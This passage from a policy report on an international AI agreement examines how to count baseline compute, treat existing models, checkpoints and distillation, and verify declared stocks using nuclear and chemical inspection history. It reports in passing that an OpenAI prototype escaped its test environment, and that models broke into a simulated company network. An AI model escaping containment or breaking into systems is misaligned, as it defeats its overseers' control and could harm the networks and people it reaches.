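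The 13 to 1 ratio compares Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with Chinese owners. It includes data centres that these five companies have built abroad, but leaves out other American owners and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting them would lower the ratio by owner to about 10 to 1 at the low end of that range and 5 to 1 at the high end.

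Nine to one is therefore a reasonable working figure, but negotiators could use good data to defend 7 or 13. That range is wider than the disagreement over the Japanese navy in 1921, and it could already affect policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Under that rule, sales would stop if officials counted compute by location but continue if they counted it by owner.

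National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. CSIS argues that China needs only to gather enough compute in one place for one laboratory to keep up, which it could do even with far less compute overall. American compute is spread across several rival companies. Parrack estimates that a top American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast.

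### Four rules applied to 90 and 10 units

Suppose the two countries accept the 9 to 1 ratio and start with 90 and 10 units.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 80 |
| 50% cut | 45 | 5 | 9 to 1 | 40 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 10, rising to 20 if it builds | 2 to 1, then 1 to 1 | 10, then 0 |
| Equal additions of 5 a year, after four years | 110 | 30 | 3.7 to 1 | 80 |

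China would have little reason to accept the freeze or the cut unless it feared AI more than falling behind. The equal ceiling would require the United States to give up 78 per cent of its compute. By comparison, the three largest navies cut their strength by about 40 per cent in 1922, and the resulting ratio suited the Americans.

Equal additions look like the easiest compromise because China's stock triples in four years and the United States never has to switch anything off, while the gap stays at 80 units. However, this is the only one of the four rules that lets the total grow above its starting level, from 100 to 140 units over those four years. Convergence also soon slows. The ratio of US to Chinese stock falls from 9 to 3.7 in the first four years, but takes ten more to reach 2. If only China added 5 units a year, the United States would have 90 units and China 30 after four years,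 a ratio of 3 with a total of 120.

Even so, limiting each country to 5 additional units would be severe by current standards. At the recent growth rate, the two countries' combined total would rise from 100 units to 260 in a year, an increase of 160 units, whereas the limit would allow 10.

### What a year's delay does

Growth this fast makes the date of the baseline more important than the size of most cuts. If both countries' stocks grow 2.6-fold during a year of talks, they will have 234 and 26 units. A 50 per cent cut would leave them with 117 and 13, more than each would have had under an immediate freeze. At that growth rate, halving a stock only returns it to its level about nine months earlier. Cutting the American stock from 90 units to 20 takes it back about nineteen months.

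A one-month disagreement about the cut-off date also matters, because the combined total rises from 100 to about 108 units in that time. The increase is nearly as large as China's entire stock. If a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in a year, it would gain 32 million, or about 88,000 a day, which is slightly more than the whole of Horinger.

The growth rate depends on the period and on whether it measures the total stock or new additions. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so growth in the latest year was slower than average. Additions are still accelerating. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

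Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the stock of chips by how well it runs AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. By this measure, a year's delay would raise the combined total from 100 units to 460. A country with newer chips would hold a larger share in this unit than in FLOP/s, so the choice of unit would be as contentious as the choice of date.

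An equal ceiling avoids some of these problems, since a limit of 20 units is the same whenever the parties sign. But after a year's delay, the United States would have to give up 91 per cent of its compute instead of 78 per cent, so the parties would probably raise the ceiling during the talks. The two countries' stocks are also unlikely to grow at the same rate. If China's stock doubled while the American stock grew 2.6-fold, the ratio between them would widen from 9 to 1 to almost 12 to 1.

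### Unfinished sites, orders and factories

Huawei is expected to add 60,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by early 2028. These are comparable to the half-built battleships of 1921, which Hughes's experts counted by the share of construction completed.

But a half-built data centre differs from a half-built battleship because its most valuable part, the chips, arrives last. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, found that chip supply had become the main constraint on how fast companies could add compute, and that new chip factories take years to build. An owner with an empty hall may therefore have no chips to put in it. Counting chips makes more sense than counting buildings, which would reward whoever had built the most, even if the halls were empty.

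Orders for chips are poor evidence of future holdings, as the blocked H20 sales of 2025 showed. The number of orders is also uncertain. AI Frontiers noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s by April 2026, but Bessent said they had ordered few. The closest equivalent to Hughes's rule on paper ships would be to count a chip only if the factory had made it by the cut-off date.

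Parties could still disagree about whether to count chips that have been delivered but not installed. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined compute of about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Delivered chips can take weeks or months to start working in a data centre. If the cut-off date fell during that period, the choice to include or exclude them could change the count by more than China's entire baseline.

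Chip sales can also change the other side's baseline. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so those chips would have more than doubled the stock China had at the end of 2025.

Chip factories may matter more than sites or orders, because chips last a few years while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues would therefore normally approve chip sales between parties but require both leading governments to agree before anyone transferred chipmaking equipment. They worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

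China would probably see this as a way to keep it dependent on foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory for its chips and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead of about 100 to 1 in compute, unless Huawei can buy memory abroad.

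Equal additions could therefore be worth much less to China than they appear. At the end of 2025, one unit in the 90 and 10 example would have been about 160,000 H100-equivalents, so an allowance of 5 units would be 800,000. AI Frontiers cites estimates that Huawei made 200,000 to 800,000 chips in 2025, each about three-quarters as fast as an H200, which is equivalent to 150,000 to 600,000 H100s. Unless its output rose, China could fill its allowance only by buying chips from companies that its rival controls, so the agreement would also need to give China the right to buy them.

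### Replacing old chips

A freeze also needs a rule for replacing chips that wear out or become obsolete. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that earlier generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Under a freeze on the number of chips, an owner could replace each H100 with one of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and have about two and a half times as much compute. Counting in H100-equivalents would close this loophole, as long as the unit reflected what the chips were used for.

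Negotiators could instead forbid replacement and let the stock wear out. The stock would shrink gradually, but most of the cut would come late because most of the chips are new. If every chip lasts exactly four years and the stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, about 63 per cent of working chips are less than a year old and would wear out only in the fourth year of the ban.

| Years after the freeze | Stock left without replacement | Chips to replace that year to keep the stock level |
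|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 4% |
| 2 | 87% | 9% |
| 3 | 63% | 24% |
| 4 | none | 63% |

Real chips don't all fail at exactly four years, and owners would presumably maintain them better if they couldn't buy more, but the general pattern would hold. Governments could sign such an agreement and notice almost no effect for two years, then lose most of their compute in the next two. They would then have a strong reason to renegotiate or leave, just as the agreement began to work.

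If the agreement allowed replacement, chip factories would have very little to do in the first year but would need to be back near today's output by the fourth. Few companies could keep a chip factory idle for that long. Letting factories make a quarter of the stock each year would be easier to manage, but owners would receive new chips long before the old ones wore out, so the agreement would have to make them hand in an old chip for each new one. The Soviet Union similarly had to scrap old missile launchers when it built new submarines. Scher and colleagues' rule that a chip counts until inspectors certify its destruction would serve the same purpose.

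### Chips abroad and rented chips

If an American cloud company rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, a count by location would assign them to Malaysia, a count by owner to the United States, and a count by user to China. If each country chose the method that suited it, all three might leave the chips out of their counts.

An AI developer can use far more chips than it owns. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as in all of China at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very few of them. The distinction between owning and using chips makes little difference to a national baseline, because most of OpenAI's suppliers are also American. It matters a great deal if a government has to divide its allowance among companies, or if the developer and the owner are in different countries.

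Scher and colleagues make each government responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. This is the easiest rule to verify, because a chip can be in only one place. But a country could stay within its limit at home and rent as many chips as it liked abroad. Epoch AI noted that US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, although the US government tightened those rules in November. A developer can rely less on rented chips than on its own, since the owner or the host government can cut off access as soon as the developer breaks the agreement. An agreement could therefore reasonably count rented chips when limiting research, but give them less weight when estimating breakout time.

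Other governments also have some chips. Epoch AI reports that "sovereign AI" projects, supported by governments outside the United States, made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these chips, even where a government helped pay for them. About 18 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If an agreement between the two counted only chips on their own soil, it would leave out nearly twice as much compute as China has.

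## How could an AI agreement treat models and know-how that already exist?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep using every AI model they already had, however large, but would ban anyone from training new models on the same scale. This would protect today's leaders for a few years if training methods kept improving, and indefinitely if they didn't. An agreement could instead freeze existing models, lock them away or require owners to delete them, but these rules are harder to enforce for model files than for missiles.

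### Copies, deletion and memory

Destroying a missile leaves its owner with one fewer, but a model is a file, and an owner with one copy can quickly make a thousand. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. There would be little point in limiting the number of copies, although the number that can run at once depends on chips. A baseline for models would therefore have to list which models a party has rather than how many copies.

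Copying also makes deletion hard to prove. When South Africa said it had dismantled its six bombs, inspectors could compare its account with the amount of uranium its plant had enriched. They would have no similar way to check how many copies of a model exist. A company could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a memory stick. If it has already published the weights, neither the company nor its government can recall them.

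Even if a developer deleted all of a model's weights, it would still know how to train the model again. With 100,000 H100s, each running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The first attempt takes much longer because the developer has to run experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than on the final training of released models.

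Bans on nuclear testing gave a similar advantage to countries that had already tested. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests when it stopped in 1992, and China 45 when it stopped in 1996. Both kept their data, which weapons laboratories use to check computer simulations. A country that accepts the ban without ever having tested has no such data.

Know-how can fade if nobody uses it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that in the 2000s the United States struggled to remake a material for one of its warheads because it had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. AI know-how would probably last longer, since code and training logs record much of it, but some might be lost after a halt of several decades.

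### What the draft would allow

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running a model from before the agreement | Allowed at any size |
| New training run up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| New training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap on training compute for new models is well below what the best existing ones used. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, used about four times that much. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, when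 it may be too late.

The separate cap on post-training prevents owners from using an old model as the starting point for a much better one. Under the draft, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect counts as post-training. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap of 10²³ is only 0.2 per cent of the original run. But post-training can improve a model a lot for its cost. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 147,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is

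147,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

or twice the cap. The cap would therefore prevent an upgrade of that size in a single run, but only just.

The cap applies to each run, and the draft has no clear rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so an owner might get around it by splitting the work. Three runs of 7 × 10²² FLOP would total about as much compute as DeepSeek needed. Inspectors could refuse to approve the second or third, but the owner would not have to tell them about runs below 10²² FLOP. A limit on the total post-training of each model would be safer.

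Scher and colleagues would leave old models in use for several reasons. People already rely on services such as ChatGPT, and governments would find it easier to accept an agreement that didn't take these away. The right to run AI under supervision would also give countries a reason to join. Many of the larger models have open weights, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce. Inspectors would have a chance of noticing large modifications, however, because these require many chips.

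Other drafts are stricter. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but would prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above it as well as their development, with no exception for older models. OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders estimate at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was already on sale when the draft appeared, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. This rule treats leaders and newcomers alike, but enforcing it depends on governments finding and deleting model files that people have already copied.

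### When an old model is dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues would preserve existing uses because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not yet dangerous enough to need control. They say an agreement would have to control the running of models as well as their training if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or if it could do a substantial part of AI research. A model that could do such research could find more efficient training methods and so make up for the limits on hardware.

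In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber risk. A successful attack on a simulated company falls far short of a global catastrophe, but it makes it hard to assume that every existing model is safe to run without controls.

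Evidence on whether AI can do or speed up AI research is mixed. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. But in an interview published by The News International in November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building later models was a major factor in recent gains. By June, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Models probably can't yet replace research teams, but they now seem to affect the pace of research.

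An agreement signed now would therefore need controls on the strongest existing models, which the draft mostly leaves for later. This would be difficult because, as Scher and colleagues point out, it is much easier to see whether people are training a new model than whether they are using an old one for forbidden research. AI companies already monitor their users for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how well such monitoring would work for research, and it can't cover people who run open weights on their own computers.

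The draft also has a gap in its testing rules. The coalition's technical body may require tests of models that developers train or post-train under the agreement, but an older, larger model is exempt if its owner leaves it unchanged, even though it may be the most capable of all. Extending the tests to older models would require only a small change to the text and let the parties decide model by model which ones to leave in ordinary use.

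### How long a cap would protect the leaders

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a company has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and everyone else is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival can't match that model until a fiftieth of the original compute is enough.

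| Years after signature | FLOP needed to match the old model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²³ |

The requirement drops below the cap during the fourth year. More exactly, the wait is

log 50 ÷ log 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate under the agreement, that the rival learns about the new methods, and that they work as well for a small model as for a large one. The estimate comes from past language models and might not apply to newer skills such as carrying out long tasks. MIRI says more recent data suggest much faster progress. The calculation also assumes that the owner does not improve the old model. If the owner uses its post-training allowance to apply the same new methods, the rival will need longer to catch up.

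The wait also depends on the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposals with a wide range of thresholds. The next table treats four of these thresholds as caps on new training. The last column shows what would happen if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Cap on new training (FLOP) | Wait at threefold progress | Wait at tenfold progress |
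|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10²⁴ | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁵ | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

A stricter cap protects the owners of old models for longer. A government could therefore support a strict cap because it fears superintelligence or because it wants to keep its lead, and other governments would have trouble telling which reason it had.

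In this case the leaders include China as well as the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, while developers elsewhere would need perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped. The cap would mainly delay those other countries, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 date did for nuclear weapons. They could still use the open models that Chinese and American companies have published, but they couldn't train an equivalent of the best closed ones.

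### Why the draft restricts research

If methods keep improving, the cap has to fall to have the same effect. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall after four years to about 10²², the size below which the draft requires no approval. The largest cluster that governments could safely leave unmonitored would also shrink by two-thirds each year, from sixteen H100s to less than one after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

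Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size on the first day of the agreement would shorten the 3.6-year wait to about 1.8 years.

They would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a discovery made in secret would be hard to use at that scale.

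The more effectively a research ban prevents superintelligence, the more it favours whoever has the best models when it starts. If the ban worked perfectly, their lead would be permanent, because a rival limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would never catch up with a model trained on fifty times as much. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI as a drawback of their plan, but American companies would keep much of that lead through their existing models, though they could hardly extend it.

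Changing the cap would be a political decision. The draft gives both the United States and China a veto, so a party with weaker models could block a reduction and a party with stronger ones could block an increase. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have let a majority of a fifteen-member council decide. That would make it easier for the cap to keep up with progress, but neither power seems likely to accept it. Miotti's draft would have all the parties review the threshold at least once a year. At the threefold rate, a cap that was right at one review would be three times too high a year later.

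### Know-how as a holding

Few people have the skills to build the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred are critical. Under the draft, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some former AI companies. An agreement could also help researchers find other work. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

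This controls how people use their know-how without removing it. A country with a hundred experienced researchers when the agreement starts would still have them a year later and could bring them back together if the agreement collapsed. It would restart faster than a country that had never trained a large model, even if both had the same chips.

The draft would also make it harder for developers to keep their methods secret. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit all of its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. An American company that wanted to use an unpublished technique would therefore have to show it to Chinese inspectors, who couldn't take the files away but could remember what they had read. The company could keep the technique secret only by not using it in large runs.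 The draft might spread know-how between the two leading countries, which would narrow the gap between them and could make a later race more dangerous.

### Unfinished runs and unreleased models

A half-trained model usually works, unlike a half-built battleship. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run, and can use one after a short final phase of training. A model stopped halfway is also more than half as good as the finished one would have been. At the threefold rate, doubling compute is worth about seven and a half months of progress in methods, so a company that had to stop halfway would lose roughly that much.

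Under the draft, a government that discovers a run above the cap must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft doesn't mention deleting the checkpoint. If the checkpoint counts as a model created before the agreement, its owner could keep using it and train it further within the post-training limit. Developers would then have a strong incentive to start as large a run as possible before the agreement took effect, just as the long notice before the 1976 limit on nuclear tests encouraged large tests before the deadline. A site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2, could perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day, and fifty times that in two months.

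Negotiators could let companies use only checkpoints from before an earlier date, such as the day talks began. A company could still finish a run after that date, but it would have to lock away the resulting model if the agreement took effect. Alternatively, negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol's rule for unfinished factories and let a company complete a run that it had contracted for and declared in advance, up to the declared size. This exception would be fairer to a developer that had planned the run for a year, but it would add another very capable model to those already in use. Since half a run produces a usable model, the case for letting companies finish is weaker than it was for factories.

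Unreleased models are harder to handle because outsiders may not know they exist. The draft would protect them, since protection depends on when a model was created, not when it was released. The OpenAI prototype that escaped its test environment in July would be protected, although nobody outside the company had been using it. Scher and colleagues' main reasons for leaving old models in use don't apply to such a model, since no hospital or business depends on it and its owner may have held it back because it was dangerous.

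Using a release date to decide which models qualify would be easier to check, but it would tempt companies to release unfinished or dangerous models early. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a model to have had ordinary customers for some months before the cut-off date. Scher and colleagues suggest stages for reaching a full agreement, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities but not their weights. If those reports covered internal models, the two governments would at least know which unreleased models existed and what they could do.

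### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also transfer a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, one model answers a large number of questions and the developer trains another on the answers. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train smaller models, including one with 32 billion weights. Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the developer went through them twice, the extra training took

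6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is less than a sixth of the amount that would require approval under the draft, and sixteen H100s could do it in about a day. The smaller model didn't match R1 and had already been through a long training run, so distillation is no substitute for training from scratch. But a country that had only open models could use distillation to bring them closer to the best closed models well before the 3.6 years were up.

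OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and American officials have accused Chinese developers of doing it anyway. An agreement could count the compute used to train a model toward the total of any model trained on its answers, which would put any model trained on a very large model's answers over the cap. But inspectors would have to know where the training data came from, and the internet is full of AI-written text. Model owners can more easily watch for customers who send huge numbers of questions. This monitoring would protect the leaders' position as well as the agreement, so other countries might reasonably ask for something in return.

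Open weights limit what any of these rules can achieve. People would go on running and adapting open models, mostly with too few chips for anyone to notice. A government can stop the publication of new weights but cannot recall those already published, even if a company released a dangerous model the week before signature. The parties therefore have a reason to agree to a standstill on open releases early in the talks, before they settle anything else about models.

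### The European Union's transition rules

The EU's AI Act, which regulates models instead of capping them, temporarily grandfathers older ones. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and include requirements that developers publish a summary of their training data and follow copyright law. The rules cover models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under *Article 111*, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

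Many of the models that qualified will have few users left when the two extra years end, so the extension is close to a full exemption. It doesn't seem to have caused a rush to release models before the cutoff, however. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. The duties are fairly light, and a company would have more reason to hurry if missing the date meant it could never release the model.

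The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The amendment kept the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models. It gave generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking the images, sound, video or text they produce as artificial.

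The EU also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, because the technical standards that companies needed were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for most of these systems will now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. A high-risk system that is on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, according to a guide to the Act also titled *Article 111*. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The delay also moved the cut-off date for the exemption, so any system that companies sell to private customers in those sixteen months can also be exempt. Negotiators who postpone an AI agreement could unintentionally increase the number of exempt systems in the same way.

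The EU's outright bans on certain uses of AI apply however old the system is. The 2026 amendment extended these bans to AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An AI agreement could similarly allow old models in general but ban particular uses, such as cyberattacks or research on more capable AI, from the first day.

Modified models also caused difficulty in the EU. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes two clear cases. The original and modified versions both get extra time to comply if both were on the market before August 2025, and neither does if both came later. An old model that another company modifies after that date is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.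 For an original trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this threshold is about 170 times the post-training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would be far too high for an agreement meant to stop progress, because developers can greatly improve a model with much less compute.

### Use, freezing, escrow or deletion

| Option | What the owner can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the model and train it a little further | Some models may be dangerous to run |
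| Freeze | Run the model without changing its weights | The owner can't correct faults by retraining |
| Escrow | Nothing without the other party's consent | Somebody may have kept a copy |
| Deletion | Nothing | A copy may survive, or the owner may train the model again |

For open models, continued use is the only realistic choice. It also makes sense for most commercial models, since much of the harm from losing them would fall on their users. A complete freeze would be stricter than the draft, but it would stop companies from fixing a model that turned out to help people make weapons. A frozen model could also still become more capable. Scher and colleagues note that someone might discover a new way of writing instructions that makes an old model perform much better, and owners can give a frozen model better tools or more computing time for each answer.

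Escrow suits models that are dangerous or have no customers. The owner would encrypt the weights, destroy the other copies, and divide the key between two governments so that neither could decrypt the weights alone. OpenAI did something similar on its own when it encrypted its escaped prototype, but it presumably still has the whole key. An owner might accept escrow more readily than deletion because it could get the model back if the agreement ended, and the parties could agree to decrypt the model for safety research. But each government would need the other's half of the key, so a government that expected the agreement to collapse would have a strong reason to keep a secret copy.

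Deleting a model makes most sense when its owner no longer has enough unmonitored chips to train it again. A company with 100,000 free H100s would need two weeks to replace a deleted model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With only the sixteen H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored, it would need about 250 years.

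## How can a declared starting stock be checked?

Inspectors can check a declared stock of chips fairly easily in person. Finding out whether the owner left anything off the list is much harder, especially for things built before there were inspectors to count them. Inspectors were able to check for omissions in South Africa's declared nuclear material by using old plant records. In Syria, inspectors found undeclared chemical bombs only after the government fell.

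### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. In the lake example, the Hales can check that the Moores' list is correct by counting the six boats at the dock, but that won't tell them whether the list is complete, because the Moores could keep a seventh boat in a barn.

Inspectors can check a declaration's correctness by examining a small random sample of the items on it. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips, and 5 per cent of them don't exist. Inspectors who pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that doesn't exist. But even inspecting every chip on the list wouldn't show whether the government has others it didn't declare.

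The IAEA learned this lesson from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly near sites the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

Once inspections begin, inspectors can watch new items leave the factory. For older items, they depend on records that the owner kept for its own purposes and may have altered or thrown away. Some materials also carry physical traces of how and when they were made.

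### South Africa's plant records

South Africa accepted inspections on 16 September 1991 and declared the nuclear material it had at the end of that month. The IAEA's members asked for proof that the declaration was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had made since the 1970s.

They concentrated on a pilot plant that had produced highly enriched uranium between January 1978 and November 1989. An enrichment plant divides the uranium-235 in its feed between a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste without creating any more, so the amount of uranium-235 going in should equal the amount coming out.

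Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator declares 300 kilograms of product at 90 per cent enrichment, which accounts for 270 kilograms of the uranium-235. The other 441 kilograms should be in the waste, at a concentration of about 0.44 per cent. If inspectors measure 0.42 per cent instead, the waste accounts for only 419 kilograms, leaving 22 unexplained. That is almost the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, from a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points in the measured concentration.

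The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the inspectors' calculation for the real plant also showed a discrepancy. The operator had measured its product carefully but not its waste, which it thought had little financial value. The inspectors therefore looked for other evidence. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Operating logs, transfers between plants and, from 1980, electricity consumption were all consistent with the declared output. In September 1992 the inspectors reported finding "no evidence" of anything missing.

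Nobody had told the inspectors that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The government had melted down the uranium from its bombs and returned it to the civilian nuclear corporation ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, so it listed the uranium without disclosing that it had come from bombs. The inspectors had even visited a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. They saw a metal building that officials described as an air force store and workshop.

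South Africa's president disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. By September, inspectors had made 22 missions there and examined many thousands of records, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The records explained most of the discrepancy. The declared amount was also consistent with the inspectors' estimate of how much the pilot plant could have produced.

Inspectors in South Africa could not reconstruct how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices, because the weapons makers had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no records. Heinonen notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that work on the country's low-enriched uranium also continued after the 1993 report. South Africa was close to the best case for a completeness check, with few plants, unusually good records and a government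 that opened every site the inspectors asked to see.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. It put the amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb, according to Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*.

By July the inspectors' samples contradicted this account. The mixture of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. One isotope slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium indicates when the plant separated the plutonium. Waste from the same batch should match the plutonium it came from. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the plutonium matched neither the stated history of the fuel nor the waste. North Korea had apparently separated plutonium more than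 once.

The samples couldn't show how much was missing. The IAEA could say only that the amount might be "grams or kilograms", and wanted samples from two sites it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one, but only the part above ground. North Korea refused further access, saying the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from another country. On 12 March 1993 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three weeks later the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement.

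Albright reported that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium. More than a decade later, the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* still allowed for up to about 10 kilograms of undeclared plutonium from before 1992. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so nobody could say whether North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb when the inspections began. Anyone estimating its later stock had to include that uncertainty.

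### Syria's amended declaration

After Syria joined the chemical weapons convention in 2013, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production plants it declared and of the chemicals it sent abroad. But Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times before losing power in December 2024 and still didn't satisfy the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

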